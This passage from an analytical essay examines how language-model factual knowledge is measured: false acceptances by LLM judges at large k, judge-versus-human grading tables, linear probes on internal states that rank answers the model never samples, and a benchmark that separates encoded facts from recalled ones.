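The more varied a model's wrong answers are, the more chances the judge has to mark one correct by mistake. If training reduces this variety, judge errors will raise the before-training curve more than the after-training curve at large k and bring the two curves closer together.

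Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argue in *Inference Scaling fLaws* that if a system keeps sampling until a checker accepts an answer, the checker's rate of false acceptances limits the system's accuracy, however many samples it draws. This is because drawing more samples doesn't lower that rate.

Yang and colleagues compared their judge with human graders on 200 answers from Llama and Qwen models to questions in Natural Questions and TriviaQA, half of them from before training and half from after. The human graders marked 80 answers wrong, 44 from before training and 36 from after, and the judge accepted none of them. This is reassuring about pass@1, but with so few wrong answers tested, the judge could still accept up to about 3.7% of wrong answers overall, and up to about 8% of those from after training.

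To rule out a 0.5% error rate, the judge would have to grade about 600 wrong answers without accepting any. Keeping the chance of wrongly crediting a question below 5% at k = 256 would require an error rate of about 0.02%, and confirming that rate would take about 15,000 wrong answers. It would be much easier to check the accepted answers on questions where the judge accepted only one or two, since a single mistake on those questions can turn a failure into a success.

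Gekhman and colleagues used a similar approach for their judge, Qwen2.5 14B. Wrong answers outnumbered correct ones by about 60 to 1, so a random sample would have contained few correct answers. Instead, they checked 540 answers the judge had accepted and 540 it had rejected, leaving out exact matches, and weighted the results to reflect the full dataset.

For questions about spouses, 129 of the 135 accepted answers that were checked were correct. This suggests that the judge wrongly accepted about 130 answers in total and correctly rejected about 311,000, so it accepted only about 0.04% of wrong answers. But if errors at that rate were independent, the judge would still accept at least one of 256 wrong answers about 10% of the time.

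### Correct answers that the judge misses

The human graders in Yang and colleagues' comparison counted 56 correct answers before training and 64 after it. The judge missed 11 and 5 of these, so it counted a rise from 45 to 59. Yang and colleagues also tested five other judges on the same answers. None accepted a wrong answer, but they disagreed about the size of the improvement:

| Grader | Correct before (of 100) | Correct after (of 100) | Rise |
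|---|---|---|---|
| People | 56 | 64 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B (used in the study) | 45 | 59 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 43 | 57 | 14 |
| GPT-5 | 47 | 55 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50 | 59 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41 | 47 | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51 | 60 | 9 |

These samples are too small to measure the effect of training. A rise of 8 in samples of 100 could easily be chance, and the drop in missed answers from 11 of 56 to 5 of 64 could be chance too. If the drop is real, a model that knew the answer to 40% of the questions both before and after training would appear to improve from 32% to 37%, only because the judge recognised more of its correct answers.

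Yang and colleagues suggest that training made the answers more definite and so easier to grade.

As with exact match, correct answers that the judge rejects mainly lower the curve at small k, because further attempts usually produce an answer that it accepts. But if a question's reference answer is wrong or too narrow, the judge may reject the correct answer every time, no matter how many samples are drawn.

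### Facts that 1,000 samples miss

Sampling can also underestimate a model's knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues tested whether models contain information about correct answers that they hardly ever give. They used Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), Mistral (7 billion) and Gemma 2 (9 billion), with about 1,700 questions on four of the hard-to-guess relations, excluding the one about people's children.

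For each question, they took one greedy answer and 1,000 samples at temperature 1. For 56% of questions, all the sampled answers were wrong. If the reference answer was missing from the samples, they added it to the candidates. They then scored every candidate in several ways and measured how often each method ranked correct answers above wrong ones.

Three of the methods used only the model's output probabilities. The first used the probability of generating the answer, and the second adjusted that probability for the answer's length. The third asked the model whether the answer was correct and used the probability of a positive reply.

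The remaining method used the model's internal states, which are the numbers it computes as it processes the question and a proposed answer. Gekhman and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict from these numbers whether the answer was correct. They trained it on 2,000 other questions that the model had answered correctly under greedy decoding, pairing each correct answer with a wrong one sampled at a high temperature. If they had included questions the model could not answer, the classifier might have learned to recognise easy questions instead of correct answers.

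One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine with the same code, and Gemma confused the two:

| Candidate | Probability of generating it | Classifier score |
|---|---|---|
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.465 |

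Pairing each correct candidate with each wrong one gives eight pairs. The generation probabilities ranked the correct candidate higher in three pairs, and the classifier did so in all eight. Gemma never produced the reference answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 samples, yet the classifier scored it highest.

Across all 12 combinations of model and relation, the classifier ranked answers better than any method based on output probabilities. Its average relative advantage was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

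In 9% of questions, the classifier ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Gekhman and colleagues also counted the questions that met a stricter set of conditions: the model sampled no correct answer in any wording, the reference answer had a probability below 1%, and the classifier ranked every correct candidate above every wrong one. These made up 7.2% of questions, or about one in eight of those with no correct sample.

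They also used the classifier to choose one answer from the samples. These are the averages across the three models:

| How the answer is chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random sample | 13.3% |
| Greedy decoding | 21.2% |
| Most common sample | 22.0% |
| Highest classifier score | 23.7% |
| Highest classifier score, with the reference added if missing | 32.0% |
| Any correct sample (perfect choice) | 44.3% |

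The last row is essentially pass@1000. In about 21% of questions, the model produced a correct answer at least once, but the classifier preferred a wrong one. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that some of these correct answers may have been guesses. In another 8% or so, the classifier would have chosen the correct answer, but the model never produced it. So pass@1000 may have counted some answers the model did not know and missed some it did know.

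### Is ranking an answer first the same as knowing it?

Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge as the ability to rank correct answers above plausible wrong ones, and acknowledge that other definitions are possible. Their definition does not require the model to know related facts, so a model could count as knowing that Paris is the capital of France without knowing that Paris is in France. They also tested only one wording of each question.

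Ranking an answer first is closer to recognising a name on a list than to recalling it. Someone who can't remember who wrote a book may still pick the author from ten names. We might say this person knows the answer, or only that the name seems familiar. For a language model, it is more useful to ask whether the answer's high score depends on the particular fact.

Some high scores could have causes other than knowledge. A classifier that scored at random would put the reference first about 5% of the time among 20 wrong candidates, but almost never among several hundred. The classifier might also favour names that are often correct answers, such as a large record label. Or it might favour names that look more normal than the others, because its correct training examples were greedy answers, while the wrong ones were sampled at a temperature of 2, which tends to produce odder text.

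These explanations have limits, because the reference answer also had to beat the wrong answers the model gave most often, which are usually normal names too. Gekhman and colleagues also chose relations with many possible answers and removed overlapping questions from the classifier's training data. A stronger test would add the correct answers to other questions as extra wrong candidates. If the classifier still ranked the right author first among dozens of real authors, popularity or a normal-looking name would be an unlikely explanation.

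Even then, the result would show only that the model's internal states connect the subject with the answer, not that the model could use this connection to produce the answer. To test whether it could, researchers could run the classifier on inaccessible@128 questions before fine-tuning and check whether the questions that fine-tuning later repairs are the ones where the reference answer ranks first. If they are, the repairs are more likely to be recall of stored facts than better guesses.

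### Separating stored facts from recalled facts

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* varies the prompt to test whether a model has stored a fact, so its method also works for models whose internal states are not public. Its benchmark has ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The researchers tested 13 models, sampling eight answers per question at temperature 1, and graded more than 4 million answers.

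Two of the ten questions test whether the model has encoded the fact. In one, the model sees the original Wikipedia passage up to the point where the answer appears and has to continue it. In the other, it sees the same passage followed by a direct question. A fact counts as encoded if the model is right more than half the time on either task. The researchers switched reasoning off for these tests so that the model could not work out the answer.

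Four other questions test recall without the passage. Two follow the order in which the passage states the fact, and two reverse it. For example, the reverse of "Where did Oasis play its first gig?" might be "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?" A fact counts as known only if the model is right more than half the time on all four. The last four questions are multiple-choice versions.

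The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% of all the facts without reasoning, and 11–12% with it. In models optimised for reasoning, turning reasoning on recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had encoded but not directly recalled, but only 5–20% of those it had not encoded. This difference suggests that the encoding test does detect whether a model has encoded a fact.

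Part of the gap between encoding and recall comes from the scoring rules. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two tasks, but as recalled only if it passes all four of the others. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each of the six tasks, it would be scored as encoding 99% of the facts but recalling only 66%. Real results for the same fact are not independent, so the effect is probably smaller, but it still makes the gap hard to interpret.

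Comparisons that apply the same rule to both groups are more convincing. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of facts from the most viewed Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least viewed, a 5-point difference. Among the encoded facts, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the obscure ones, a 21-point difference. Obscurity therefore affected recall much more than it affected encoding.

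The multiple-choice results support the distinction between recognising and recalling. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when the question followed the order of the passage and 74% when the question reversed that order. But in multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder for any of the 13 models and were easier for nine.

The passage could help a model infer an answer it had not stored. The researchers tried to prevent this by choosing facts that were hard to guess from the preceding text, but a passage of about 100 words still narrows the possible answers.

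A recall failure in this benchmark also does not imply a failure at large k. If a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, the benchmark counts the fact as not known, but pass@8 for that question is 98%. A few more samples might therefore produce correct answers for many of the benchmark's recall failures.

The high encoding rates apply to the largest models and to facts from Wikipedia. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not encoded fell from 85% in the model with 1 billion parameters to 23% in the model with 27 billion. Yang and colleagues trained mostly models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so their models may not have encoded many of the facts they failed to give.

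Running the encoding test before fine-tuning would help separate these cases. If a model could complete the original passage before fine-tuning but could answer the plain question only afterwards, fine-tuning probably made a stored fact easier to recall. If it could do neither before fine-tuning, it more likely learned the fact or became better at guessing.
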